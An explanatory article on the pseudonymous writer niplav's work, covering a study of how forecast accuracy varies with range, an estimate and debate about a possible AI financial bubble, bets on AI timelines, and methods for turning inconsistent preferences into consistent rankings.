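# niplav's writing on forecasting, AI timelines, preferences and decision theory

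## Who niplav is and what niplav expects from AI

niplav is the pseudonym of a writer on forecasting, decision theory and artificial intelligence. They keep a personal site, niplav.site, and copy some of its longer pieces to LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, and to the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, the message board of a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good. They also post on X as @niplav_site. Their main pieces are a data study of forecasting accuracy, a mathematical project on repairing inconsistent preferences, an essay on brain-computer interfaces (devices that read signals from the brain or write signals to it), and a proposed measure of how alike two programs are. On AI timelines, meaning estimates of when AI will reach some level of ability, niplav's public record consists of forum comments, and none of them gives a date.

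niplav guards the pseudonym at some cost. In the course of the preference project they computed a number sequence that was missing from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, the standard catalogue. Its editors require a real-world identity from contributors, which niplav (2022) was not willing to reveal, so they published the sequence on their own site and named it the niplav numbers.

When niplav copies writing to a forum, they note where it came from. The EA Forum version of their forecasting study, *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, opens with "cross-posted from niplav.site". In the LessWrong version of *Turning Some Inconsistent Preferences into Consistent Ones*, niplav gave the older address niplav.github.io and warned readers that the text was a draft, with "working (but very slow) code for one special case". When LessWrong users reviewed the posts of 2020, niplav recommended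 leaving out the forecasting study, partly because it had contained large mistakes and might still contain some. In a one-line biography on the EA Forum, niplav says they follow Crocker's rules, which means that others may criticise them bluntly.

### How niplav marks uncertainty

At the top of each page on the site, niplav lists its creation and last modification dates, its status, its importance as a number, and their confidence in it. The 2022 page on inconsistent preferences has the status "notes", an importance of 8 and the confidence "likely". *Notes* (niplav, 2019), a collection of short texts on unrelated topics, has the status "in progress", an importance of 3 and the confidence "other".

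A single label such as "likely" covers a page's definitions, computed results and speculation, so niplav also attaches probabilities to individual claims, in small type after the words they qualify. For example, in *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences*, the long write-up of the preference project, niplav puts 57% on some better theory superseding the von Neumann-Morgenstern (vNM) axioms, on which the whole project is built. These axioms are four conditions under which a person's preferences can be written as a utility function, a single scale of numbers. In a shorter summary, niplav (2023) wrote that they chose the axioms for convenience, without endorsing them as the ideal of rationality.

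Readers can see from the 57% how strongly niplav holds the view, which they couldn't from "plausible" alone. But the forecast has no deadline and no agreed definition of "better", so nobody can score it.

### Calibration and the Brier score

Scoring matters for much of niplav's work, and two ideas do most of it. Forecasters have good calibration when their stated probabilities match what happens: of the things they give 30%, about 30% come true. Checking this takes many forecasts. The Brier score, by contrast, applies to each forecast separately. It is the squared gap between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, where *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

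(*p* − *o*)²

Lower scores are better. A forecast of 30% scores (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 if the event happens and (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 if it does not.

Suppose Ana gives 30% to each of ten events, and three of them happen. Her average score is (3 × 0.49 + 7 × 0.09) / 10 = 0.21. If she had given each event 50%, she would have scored 0.25 whatever happened. Ben gives 90% to the three events that happen and 10% to the other seven, and averages 0.01. Ana was perfectly calibrated, but Ben scored much better because he could tell which events were more likely to happen.

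Now suppose four of Ana's ten events happen. Her average rises to 0.25, the same as if she had said 50% for every event. Saying 40% each time would have given her 0.24. Ana was overconfident, because her 30% was further from 50% than her knowledge justified.

### The AI-bubble estimate

niplav's most definite public number about AI answers a question about finance. Bouchard (2023), in *Yarrow's Quick takes*, a thread of short EA Forum posts that Yarrow Bouchard has kept adding to since 2023, ran an informal poll on 15 November 2025. Bouchard, who doubts that human-level AI is near, asked for the probability that the US AI industry, "including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google, and others", is in a financial bubble that will pop before January 1, 2031. Several reliable sources, such as *The Wall Street Journal*, the *Financial Times* or *The Economist*, were to be the judges. Her own answer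 was 90%.

niplav replied on 16 November with 30%, "maybe 35%", and settled on 30% the next day. The written answers are a better record than the poll's slider, which Bouchard herself found confusing: it described one vote as "50% 100% probability" when the marker stood at 75%.

niplav gave brief reasons for staying well below Bouchard. One was "time horizons!", which refers to the length of the tasks AI models can complete, measured by the research group METR in the time a skilled person would need. That length had been growing exponentially. niplav also pointed to how useful the models had become in their job and private life, and to six years of visible improvement. The most consequential reason was that "we only need to automate machine learning research", which they did not think was the hardest thing to automate. If AI systems could do that research, they could help build better systems,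 which would do it better still. This runaway process is called a software intelligence explosion when it is driven by better algorithms and training methods rather than more chips.

Bouchard objected that METR's own evidence conflicted. METR had published the rising graph, but also a study of AI coding assistants that, in her summary, found the tools slowed people down while making them feel faster. niplav admitted they would not have predicted this. They gave what they called the standard retort, that the study had tested a worst case by looking at experienced developers working on large existing codebases. They added that they used software tools every week that they would never have bothered to write without AI. This is fair evidence that the models are useful to niplav, but it does little to show whether customers will pay enough to justify the investment.

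Bouchard then objected to what people infer from the graph. She argued that they generalize from results on a narrow set of benchmark tasks to software engineering in general, and from there to everything humans do. niplav's argument doesn't depend on the second generalization, since automating one field would be enough. It does depend on a version of the first, from well-defined test tasks to open-ended research, which niplav did not defend in the thread.

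However, niplav said their probability of a bubble had recently gone up, mostly because some capabilities they had expected "didn't start showing up". They did not name the capabilities and called the judgement subjective.

niplav wrote in a footnote that they were overconfident around 30% on Metaculus, a site where users forecast public questions, and slightly overconfident in the same range on Fatebook, a tool for logging personal predictions. For the prediction market Manifold, they wrote "who can tell". They did not say how large the error was. If they meant overconfidence in the usual sense, as in Ana's example above, correcting for it would raise the 30%, perhaps to the previous day's 35% or higher. But niplav was trying to keep the bias in mind, so the 30% may already include some correction.

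Although niplav gave a low estimate for a bubble, they have also expressed pessimism about AI. In an older comment about someone who put the chance of extinction or a similar outcome from AI at 5%, niplav described themselves as "far more pessimistic", again without giving a number. They still thought it sensible to invest in AI companies even if extinction is likely, reasoning that one investor's money barely moves the market and that being richer at such a crucial time could be worth a great deal.

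### Can a bubble pop and an intelligence explosion both happen?

niplav tied the two subjects together with a strong claim: worlds in which a bubble pops are worlds without a software intelligence explosion. In those worlds, they wrote, either useful products arrive too late to sustain the investment, or few useful products follow the existing ones. The thought behind this is easy to reconstruct. AI that rapidly improves itself would be so valuable that today's prices would turn out to be justified.

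If the claim is right, a 30% chance of a pop before 2031 leaves at most a 70% chance of an explosion before 2031, which only loosely limits what niplav can believe about timelines. Someone who gives the explosion a 10% chance would need to give the pop a one in three chance if there is no explosion by then (0.3 / 0.9). Someone who gives the explosion a 50% chance would need to give the pop a 60% chance in that case (0.3 / 0.5). niplav stated neither the chance of an explosion nor the chance of a pop without one, so the estimate cannot be turned into an arrival date.

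The claim is also too strong. *Is the AI industry in a bubble*, Bouchard's longer post, defines a bubble as a period when prices greatly exceed what the long-term fundamentals justify. This definition is about prices at a particular time, and a technology can succeed after its investors have lost their money. Two other people in the thread compared the situation to the dot-com crash. The user titotal expected some sort of pop, after which people would keep using AI as they kept using the internet. David Mathers pointed out that a bubble is possible even if some AI companies make a lot of money. Investors could panic in 2027 and researchers could still automate their own work in 2030. The crash would probably delay the researchers by making computing power harder to finance, but a delay of a year or two fits within the poll's five-year window. An explosion at one company could also wipe out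 the value of its competitors.

Once an explosion is under way, it is hard to see the whole industry collapsing for lack of revenue. But an explosion could still follow a crash, so any probability of both happening has to be added to niplav's 30%.

Mathers raised a different problem, which lowers the estimate. He doubted that AI has to be very useful to be profitable, since Facebook and TikTok make money from advertising without being much help at work. Bouchard answered that a chatbot query costs far more to serve than a web page, so advertising might not cover it. Neither had figures, but if Mathers is right, the industry could avoid a crash without either an explosion or the wave of useful products that niplav had in mind.

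The exclusion also affects how to interpret a crash. Bouchard had already asked, in *If an AI financial bubble popped, how much would that change*, whether a popped bubble should change people's minds about near-term human-level AI. On niplav's view, it should nearly rule out an explosion before 2031. The dot-com comparison suggests a smaller update that depends mostly on why investors left.

### A year later

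In late September 2026 Bouchard was still looking for someone to bet against a pop, so the poll question remains open. A 30% risk spread evenly over the period is about 7% a year, so getting through the first year without a pop would lower the estimate for the remaining years only to about 25%.

Technical progress is more informative. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that nearly everyone had underestimated progress, although company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Todd himself had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026, and they reached 94% by September. This weakens niplav's only stated reason for thinking a bubble more likely, which was that some capabilities had failed to appear. niplav never named those capabilities,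 so nobody can check whether they have since arrived.

Revenue grew quickly too. By Todd's count, OpenAI and Anthropic together reached $100 billion in annualized revenue by July 2026. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Remmelt and Abramovitch (2025) defined a crash by the end of 2026 as at least two of three events: OpenAI's revenue for 2025 or 2026 falling below $1.6 billion, Anthropic's falling below $400 million, or Nvidia's data-center revenue falling below $8.5 billion in any quarter. Their stakes of $5,000 against $25,000 implied a probability of about 17%. Such a collapse in sales now looks unlikely. Bouchard's poll set no such criteria, and share prices and spending may still have grown even faster than revenue.

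If the bubble has popped by 2031, niplav's 30% will score 0.49 and Bouchard's 90% will score 0.01. If it has not, the scores will be 0.09 and 0.81. One question isn't enough to tell which of them is the better forecaster.

### Betting on short timelines

Bouchard has tried to bet on disagreements this large. In *Invitation for bets*, Bouchard (2026) offered small bets on several AI questions, with the money going to a charity of the winner's choice. She kept the sums small because she thought the practical and legal obstacles to larger bets were too great. One reader asked why she did not just sell Nvidia shares short, which pays off when the price falls. Another answered that a short seller who is right about a crash can still lose heavily by being a year early.

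Bets on short AI timelines are also difficult because someone who expects AI to end the world, or to make money meaningless, has no use for winnings that arrive afterwards. The usual solution, which the economist Bryan Caplan describes in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, is for the optimist to pay first. Caplan gave Greg Colbourn $250, and Colbourn owes him $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world has not ended by January 1, 2030. Ignoring interest, someone who thinks the world has a 50% chance of ending by then would expect to break even.

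The arrangement is in effect a loan, so the optimist has to trust the borrower. In an EA Forum exchange about such bets, niplav considered a cross between an end-of-the-world bet and a bet of a fixed proportion of one's net worth. The other person did not want to lend money for seven years to a stranger abroad whom they could not force to repay. niplav conceded that they had forgotten how hard such bets are, and wondered whether a trusted third person who knew both bettors could help. They also mentioned a blockchain escrow, a locked fund that either side could destroy, but expected it to be too complicated to be worth setting up.

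The same problem came up in the comments on *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 kEUR that AI will not kill us*, where someone offering to take bets of up to $250,000 discussed ways to guarantee repayment. They preferred to stake their public reputation, but could not expect strangers to accept that. They had been told that using their house as collateral would probably not be enforceable, and escrow would tie up the funds. This is a serious drawback because the pessimist takes the bet to have the money while it is still worth something. niplav's use of a trusted third person at least leaves the money free to spend, though someone still has to cover the debt if the borrower does not pay.

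## Whether forecasts get worse the further ahead they look

niplav's 30% for an AI bubble was a forecast about the following five years. How much anyone can know about events that far away is the subject of *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, in which niplav compares tens of thousands of forecasts with what happened. They call the time between making a forecast and learning the outcome its range. The horizon of a set of forecasts is the range at which they become no better than chance.

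In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, written for the grantmaker then called Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2019) had already tried to find out how accurate forecasts of ten years or more had been. Muehlhauser concluded that we can learn very little from the old ones. We can check a 1972 prediction that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000, but not a 1964 prediction that reliable weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, because the forecaster never said how accurate a "reliable" forecast had to be. Most forecasters also left out probabilities, so nobody can check their calibration.

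niplav knew of no large collection of long-range forecasts with known outcomes, so they settled for shorter ranges. They took about 48,000 data points from Metaculus and 44,000 from PredictionBook, an older and more informal site for recording predictions, all on yes/no questions that had been settled. The two sets differ in kind. PredictionBook shows every user's forecast, on 13,356 questions, but lets any user decide how a question came out. Metaculus has moderators for that, but its public data contained only the community median over time, on 557 questions, with at most 101 points for each.

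A reader, CharlesD, objected that 45,000 readings of a median are not 45,000 separate predictions, since one new forecast barely moves the median. niplav agreed. Both sets also contain few forecasts about the distant future. Half the forecasts are for about four months ahead or less, and fewer than a quarter are for more than a year ahead.

### Three ways to compare forecasts

Whether forecasts get worse with range can mean several things, which niplav separates with a weather example. At midnight, Bessie forecasts whether it will rain tomorrow and whether the average temperature in a week will be above 20°C. Heloïse forecasts the same two things at ten in the morning. The answer to both questions turns out to be no.

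| Question | Forecaster | Range | Probability | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain tomorrow | Heloïse | 14 hours | 10% | 0.01 |
| Rain tomorrow | Bessie | 24 hours | 30% | 0.09 |
| Above 20°C in a week | Heloïse | 158 hours | 60% | 0.36 |
| Above 20°C in a week | Bessie | 168 hours | 95% | 0.9025 |

Comparing *between forecasts* means treating the four rows as separate data points and checking whether the score rises with range, which it does here. Comparing *between questions* means averaging the scores on each question, which gives 0.05 for rain and 0.63 for temperature, and then checking whether questions with a longer range have worse averages. A question's range here is the time from its opening to its resolution. Comparing *within questions* means checking, for each question separately, whether the earlier forecast was worse. Bessie made the earlier forecast on both questions,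 and hers was worse each time.

In the example all three comparisons agree. In the real data they don't.

### What niplav found

Across individual forecasts, range had almost nothing to do with accuracy. Its correlation with the Brier score was 0.02 on Metaculus, so forecasts further ahead were very slightly worse, and −0.02 on PredictionBook, where they were very slightly better. In both datasets, range accounts for less than 0.05% of the variation in scores. Both correlations are statistically significant by the usual test, but that test assumes independent data points, and forecasts on the same question aren't independent because they share an outcome.

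Between questions, the correlation was −0.01 for Metaculus and −0.05 for PredictionBook. A correlation at least as large as the Metaculus one would turn up by chance about 81% of the time, so it is no evidence of a trend. The PredictionBook correlation is harder to attribute to chance, and it means that people did slightly better on questions with a longer range.

Within individual questions, forecasts got worse the further ahead they looked, as expected. niplav fitted a straight line to the scores on each question and averaged the slopes, giving more weight to questions with more forecasts. On Metaculus, the Brier score worsened by 0.003 for each extra day a forecast looked ahead. The first attempt on PredictionBook gave 1.37 a day, which is absurd for a score that cannot exceed 1. Many questions there had only two or three forecasts, sometimes made moments apart, and a line through two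 such points can be almost vertical. niplav then dropped every question with fewer than ten forecasts, a cutoff they call arbitrary. This left 849 questions and reduced the slope to 0.0025.

Even these slopes are useful only for their direction. As niplav points out, extending the lines past about a year gives Brier scores above 1. In the comments, the forecaster Nuño Sempere found the same direction with a simpler method. He subtracted each question's average score from the scores of its forecasts, which removes differences in difficulty, and then compared the remainders with range. Earlier forecasts did worse on both sites, though the correlation was again very small.

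### Why long questions can look easy

Forecasts can improve on every question as the date approaches, while longer-range forecasts still look better overall. For example, one question might be about a close election next month. Forecasters give the eventual winner 50% a month ahead and 60% on the last day, and score 0.25 and 0.16 (lower is better). Another question asks whether a country's population will pass some number in ten years. Forecasters give the right answer 80% ten years ahead and 90% one year ahead, and score 0.04 and 0.01. The forecasts on both questions improved with time, but when the four scores are pooled, the forecasts made years ahead score better than those made within a month.

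Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox, and niplav thinks it explains part of the PredictionBook result. People tend to ask long-range questions about things like population and climate, which change slowly and which researchers have modelled well, and short-range questions about markets and elections. niplav suspects that the effect between questions is too small to explain the whole result.

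Some systems also really do become more predictable the further ahead you look. niplav's example is a double pendulum, which is one pendulum hanging from another. Its motion is chaotic, so its position a second after release is hard to predict, but an hour later it will be hanging straight down.

Charles Dillon of Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, found in 2021 that longer-range forecasts were more accurate. According to niplav, this was probably not because experienced forecasters made more of the long-range predictions. But Dillon used PredictionBook and Metaculus, as niplav did, and extracted the PredictionBook forecasts with a variation on niplav's code. The agreement between their results is therefore only weak confirmation, and is little evidence about forecasters elsewhere. niplav doubts that the pattern continues to very long ranges, where small disturbances have decades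 to grow.

### How far ahead is the horizon?

niplav also wanted a number for the horizon. A straight line can't provide a sensible one, because it eventually leaves the range of possible scores, so they tried two curves that level off at 0.25, the score for saying 50% every time. With *x* as the range in days, the logistic curve is

B(*x*) = 0.25 / (1 + e^(*sx* + *c*)), with *s* ≤ 0 and *c* ≥ 0,

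and the exponential curve is

B(*x*) = (1 − *b*^*x*) / 4, with *b* between 0 and 1.

Neither curve quite reaches 0.25, so niplav put the horizon at the range where each curve passes 0.24, the score for assigning 51% probability to the outcome that occurs.

| Comparison and curve | Metaculus | PredictionBook |
|---|---|---|
| Between forecasts, logistic | 3.7 years | 18 years |
| Between forecasts, exponential | 75 days | 1.5 hours |
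| Between questions, logistic | 4.6 days | 1.2 days |
| Between questions, exponential | 9.3 days | 1.7 hours |
| Within questions, logistic (mean) | 5 × 10²⁰ years | 10²¹ years |
| Within questions, exponential (mean) | 4.4 years | 123 years |

niplav's own summary table has several of these figures in the wrong column and lists the 75 days under PredictionBook. The code's output, and the list of results in the LessWrong version, show that they belong to Metaculus.

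The same PredictionBook forecasts give a horizon of 18 years with the logistic curve and an hour and a half with the exponential curve, because the two curves are restricted to different starting values. PredictionBook users scored about 0.16 on average just before the outcome, and about the same at long ranges. The exponential curve must start at 0. A slow climb from there would miss the short-range scores by up to 0.16, while an immediate jump to 0.25 misses the average by only 0.09 at every range, so the jump fits better. The logistic curve can start as high as 0.125, which is already close to 0.16, so it can fit the scores while rising slowly. It has reached only 0.21 by about ten years, the longest range in the data, so the 18-year horizon is an extrapolation.

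niplav prefers the logistic curve. It fits slightly better, and nobody seriously believes that forecasters are guessing at random a hundred days out. However, its answer depends just as much on an assumption. niplav also fitted the logistic curve without the limit on its starting height. Applying the 0.24 cutoff to those fits puts the horizon at about 22 years for Metaculus and some 600 billion years for PredictionBook. Since scores on PredictionBook did not get worse with range, there is no decline from which to calculate a horizon. Both curves simply assume one.

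The definition of chance is also too generous. Sempere put the share of questions that resolved yes at about 32% on Metaculus and 38% on PredictionBook. Someone who knew only a site's share, and gave it as the forecast for every question, would score about 0.22 on Metaculus or 0.23 on PredictionBook. Forecasters at niplav's horizon would do worse than that.

The enormous within-question means come from a few questions where the fitted curve is almost flat and takes an extremely long time to reach 0.24. The medians are 4.18 days for the logistic curve and 4.64 days for the exponential, but they are suspicious because they are identical on both sites to two decimal places.

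SciPy, the software library niplav used, fits a curve by starting from a guess and adjusting it. With niplav's limits, the guess is *s* = −1 and *c* = 1 for the logistic curve and *b* = 0.5 for the exponential. Those values give horizons of exactly 4.18 and 4.64 days. On many questions the search evidently never moved from the initial guess. This happens when all the forecasts on a question came weeks before the outcome, because the starting curve is already flat at 0.25 that far ahead and small adjustments don't change the fit. niplav noticed that many questions seemed to share these values, but still listed "most expected horizons are very short" among the results, a claim the medians don't support.

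### Corrections and a second attempt

An early version of the study had a more serious error. niplav had sorted the forecasts into buckets by range and correlated the buckets' average scores with their average ranges, which gave a correlation of −0.2 for Metaculus. Sempere calculated the correlation across individual forecasts instead and got 0.02. Averaging removes most of the variation between forecasts, so a trivial relationship can look substantial. With only two buckets, the correlation is always 1 or −1, unless the averages are equal. niplav accepted the criticism and rewrote the study almost completely.

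More than a year after asking Metaculus for fuller data, niplav got access through their job to 228,872 individual forecasts on 916 questions. This data answers CharlesD's objection and gives somewhat clearer results. The correlation of range with Brier score rose to 0.08 between forecasts and averaged 0.19 within questions. Between questions it was 0.02, which could easily be chance. The logistic horizon fell from 3.7 years to 1.7, and the exponential one rose from 75 days to 111. In their checklist, niplav marks the exponential result as a failed replication, apparently because they compared it with the PredictionBook figure.

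In the new analysis, the two curves had exactly the same error between questions, which puzzled niplav. This happened because the code measured the questions' ranges in seconds this time, not days. At ranges of millions of seconds, both starting curves are flat at 0.25, so neither search moved from its starting curve and both curves made the same prediction for every question. The correlations are unaffected because they don't depend on the unit.

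niplav had written down 40 predictions about how the replication would turn out. They scored slightly worse than if they had said 50% every time.

### More data, and forecasts over 25 years

The replication used a software library that niplav wrote to make such work easier. niplav (2023), in *Iqisa*, describes it as a collection of about 4.2 million forecasts in a common format, with code for scoring them. As a demonstration, niplav compared all traders in one set of prediction markets with those who had made more than 100 trades. Their average Brier scores were 0.1592 and 0.1590, so the frequent traders were hardly better, though they may have chosen harder questions. niplav warns that some forecasts are dated after their questions resolved, which would make any forecaster look more accurate.

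About 3.9 million of the forecasts come from the Good Judgment Project, a team in a four-year forecasting competition whose data the US intelligence research agency IARPA (2017) announced for public use. They are of little help in judging long-range forecasts because most of the project's forecasts were for one to six months ahead, according to Muehlhauser.

Better evidence has since come from an older project by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. niplav quotes Tetlock's earlier statement that expert accuracy "declined toward chance five years out", although Muehlhauser found a smaller decline in Tetlock's published scores than the phrase suggests. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) examines forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead, the last of which came due in 2022. Thirteen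 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 estimated how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers. The 1997 group also forecast changes to national borders.

Accuracy fell as forecasts looked further ahead, with the Brier score worsening by about 0.002 a year on the nuclear questions and 0.005 a year on borders. Part of this decline comes from the questions themselves, because more borders change in 25 years than in five, and an event is harder to predict as its probability gets closer to 50%. A fairer test is whether the forecasters beat someone who gives every country the same probability, equal to how often such events actually occurred. Nuclear specialists beat this benchmark by a wide margin at both 10 and 25 years, even though the benchmark uses hindsight. On borders, specialists did no better than non-specialists, but both groups beat the benchmark across the three periods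 combined.

So at least some forecasts are still informative after 25 years, well beyond most of niplav's estimated horizons. But Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose slow-changing subjects to give the forecasters a "sporting chance", and PredictionBook users may have done the same unintentionally. The samples were also small, and the probability scale was so coarse that 65% of the answers were zero. The horizon for human foresight probably varies by subject, since the error grew two and a half times as fast on questions about borders as on questions about nuclear weapons.

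Nobody has a comparable record for the long-run effects of AI. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) had specialists and generalists with strong forecasting records estimate threats to humanity and then argue about them for four months. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI in the long run. Neither group changed the other's estimates much, despite incentives to share their best arguments.

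## Turning inconsistent preferences into consistent ones

niplav's most mathematical project is about what to do when a person's preferences conflict with each other. For example, someone might prefer tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea. No ranking of the three drinks agrees with all three preferences, so niplav asks which ranking comes closest.

niplav began a draft in March 2022 with one slow method. The finished paper, *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences*, adds a faster method, a comparison of the two and several proofs. niplav held it back for about a year in the hope of improving it, and published it only on LessWrong and their own site.

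### The four axioms

niplav counts preferences as consistent if they satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. These apply to lotteries, which are sets of possible outcomes with a probability attached to each. For any lotteries L, M and N:

- *Completeness*: you prefer L to M, prefer M to L, or are indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity*: if M is at least as good as L, and N at least as good as M, then N is at least as good as L.
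- *Continuity*: if M lies between L and N, some mixture of L and N is exactly as good as M.
- *Independence*: mixing L and M with the same chance of N doesn't change which you prefer. If you prefer apples to bananas, you also prefer a coin flip between an apple and a clementine to a coin flip between a banana and a clementine.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone who satisfies all four has a utility function U, and values each lottery at its average utility:

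U(L) = Σ *p*(*x*) U(*x*),

where *p*(*x*) is the probability of outcome *x*.

Whether someone breaks the axioms depends on how we describe the options. The person with circular taste in drinks may just like variety. In a summary of the project, niplav (2023) points out that if the options are whole histories of the universe, every behaviour is compatible with maximizing expected utility. The repair problem arises only when the options are coarser, such as drinks or sums of money.

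### Why repair preferences?

One reason to make preferences consistent is to help people. niplav imagines an AI assistant that learns the preferences of a gambling addict. If the assistant adopted the addict's circular preferences, it would help them lose money at the casino, although they otherwise care about money. The assistant would also have to work out which choices reflect preferences. niplav cites a result by Mindermann and Armstrong that behaviour alone isn't enough to tell, because any action could come from a preference for it or from a bias towards it. The repair methods assume that the preferences are already known.

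Another reason is the ontological crisis, the problem an agent faces when its picture of the world changes but its values still refer to the old one. For example, someone who values their continued existence might read philosophy that makes them doubt there is a single self to continue. niplav expects such a person to adapt the value to the new picture rather than drop it.

niplav also gives reasons to expect capable AI systems to become more consistent, one of which is that others can exploit them if they don't. Suppose our drinker has coffee and pays a penny to swap it for tea, another to swap the tea for juice, and a third to swap the juice for coffee. They end up with the drink they started with and three pennies poorer. Economists call this a money pump.

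But the drinker thought each swap was worth more than a penny. By their own standards they bought three improvements, and it isn't obvious why the lost pennies should matter more than those. The argument works better for the gambler, whose losses keep them from getting other things they want. Even then, it only gives the gambler a reason to change something, without showing what to change.

An agent that tries to become consistent may also fail. In an appendix, niplav quotes an example from Katja Grace in which an agent prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. The agent tries to break this circle by lowering oranges to the level of pears, but then it prefers bananas to oranges, so the circle remains. niplav's methods avoid this problem by ranking all the options together.

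### Making the fewest changes

The draft's method covers definite options, not lotteries, so only completeness and transitivity can fail. niplav draws an arrow from one option to another if the person prefers the first. No arrow between two options means the person can't compare them, and arrows in both directions mean indifference. A consistent preference is a full ranking without ties, which has exactly one arrow between every pair. The method returns the rankings that require adding or removing the fewest arrows.

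Suppose a person has three options, *a*, *b* and *c*, and their only preference is for *a* over *b*. Three rankings keep that preference: *a, b, c*; *a, c, b*; and *c, a, b*. Each requires two edits, which add preferences between *c* and the other two options. The other rankings put *b* above *a* and require four edits.

Finding the closest ranking is slow. Checking every ranking of *n* options means checking *n*! of them, which is 5,040 for seven options and about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ for 20. niplav showed that a fast method is unlikely to exist by relating the task to Slater's problem. In Slater's problem, there is exactly one arrow between every pair of options, and the task is to find the ranking that reverses the fewest arrows. Reversing an arrow takes one removal and one addition, so the ranking with the fewest edits also has the fewest reversals. A fast algorithm for niplav's method would therefore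 solve Slater's problem too. Slater's problem is NP-hard, which means that a fast algorithm for it would also give fast algorithms for thousands of other problems that have no known fast algorithm.

Ties are also common. One of niplav's examples has seven options, five of which form a circle, while the other two are each connected to it by a single arrow. The method returns 49 rankings, because it can break the circle at any of its five arrows and then place the other two options at various positions.

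niplav calls the number of tied rankings the *confusion* of a preference. They computed it for every possible set of arrows on up to five options, and for random samples with six and seven.

| Options | Share with a unique answer | Average confusion | Possible rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 1.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 28% | 2.6 | 6 |
| 4 | 16% | 4.9 | 24 |
| 5 | 9.9% | 9.4 | 120 |
| 6 (sample) | 6.2% | 18.1 | 720 |
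| 7 (sample) | 3.6% | 36.4 | 5,040 |

In the draft, niplav gave only a 20% chance to the average rising steadily. The draft's first counts were also wrong, and niplav later corrected them on the site. Confusion roughly doubles with each new option, but the number of possible rankings grows faster, so with seven options the method still rules out more than 99% of them on average. These figures rest on the assumption that every set of arrows is equally likely, which isn't true of real preferences.

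niplav's numbers come from the counts of preferences with a unique answer: 2, 8, 144, 10,752 and 3,306,240 for one to five options. These include the same pattern many times, with the options renamed or with meaningless arrows from an option to itself. Without the repeats, the counts are 1, 1, 3, 28 and 861.

A reader of the draft raised a good objection, that the simplest repair isn't always the right one and that people's preferences about their own preferences should guide the choice. A gambler who wishes they didn't prefer the casino to saving would want to remove that preference, even if removing a different one takes fewer edits.

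Someone replied that the method could penalize some edits more heavily, for example by making a removal 1.5 times as bad as an addition. That penalty would not change the result. Every ranking of *n* options has the same number of arrows, *n*(*n* − 1)/2, so each extra removal requires exactly one extra addition. The rankings with the fewest removals therefore always have the lowest total penalty, whatever the two penalties are. To reflect what the gambler wants, the penalty has to differ between arrows.

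### Fitting scores to strengths

niplav's second method allows for such differences because each arrow has a strength. It uses HodgeRank, an algorithm that Jiang and colleagues developed for combining incomplete ratings from many voters. HodgeRank gives each option a score *s* so that the differences between scores match the strengths as closely as possible. If *w*(*x*, *y*) is the strength of the preference for *x* over *y*, it minimizes the sum of

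(*s*(*x*) − *s*(*y*) − *w*(*x*, *y*))²

over all the arrows. This is a least-squares fit, the same technique people use to draw a straight line through scattered points.

Suppose someone prefers *a* to *b* by 4, *b* to *c* by 4, and *c* to *a* by 1. No scores can match all three, because the first two preferences put *a* 8 points above *c*, while the third puts it 1 point below. When there is a preference between every pair of options, the best score for an option is the sum of its leads over the others, counting deficits as negative, divided by the number of options. So *a* scores (4 − 1)/3 = 1, *b* scores (4 − 4)/3 = 0, and *c* scores (1 − 4)/3 = −1.

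| Preference | Strength | Difference in scores | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* over *b* | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| *b* over *c* | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| *c* over *a* | 1 | −2 | 3 |

The remainder, 3 at each step around the cycle, is the purely circular part of the preference, which no set of scores can express. The result ranks *a* first and *c* last, so it reverses the weakest of the three preferences. The edit method ignores the strength of preferences and would return a three-way tie.

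HodgeRank is also much faster. Its running time grows with the cube of the number of options, so doubling the options makes it take about eight times as long. One drawback is that people can change the result by exaggerating their ratings. In an example accompanying niplav's code, three voters' ratings cancel out and all three options tie. The first voter then raises their favourite's rating from 4 to 5, and it ranks first.

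Aird and Shovelain had proposed a similar separation in 2020. They imagined a space of possible situations, such as all combinations of wealth and security, with an arrow at each point showing which way the person would like to move. Circular preferences appear as swirls in this field of arrows, and a technique called Helmholtz decomposition can separate them out. niplav believed their own idea was independent, but said they might have read Aird and Shovelain's work and forgotten it.

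### How the methods compare

To compare the two methods on the same preferences, niplav gave every arrow a strength of 1 before running HodgeRank.

| Criterion | Fewest edits | HodgeRank |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves consistent preferences alone | Yes | Yes |
| Speed | NP-hard | Cubic time |
| Gives a single answer | No | Only with ties in the ranking |
| Avoids a huge number of answers | No | Only with ties in the ranking |
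| Keeps every locally consistent part | No | No |
| Keeps a clearly better group on top | Yes | No (niplav left this open) |

A locally consistent part is a group of options that the person already ranks consistently, but wouldn't if any other option were added. For example, someone might have a clear ranking of fruit but inconsistent preferences about food in general. In niplav's samples with seven options, the edit method kept 93% of these parts on average and HodgeRank kept 83%. The real gap is probably larger, because niplav counted a preference as kept even if HodgeRank turned it into a tie.

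The last criterion covers cases where the person prefers everything in one group to everything in another. The edit method always ranks the preferred group on top, because moving it there without changing the order inside either group can only reduce the number of edits. niplav conjectured that HodgeRank does the same, after checking every case with up to five options and random samples with up to 13.

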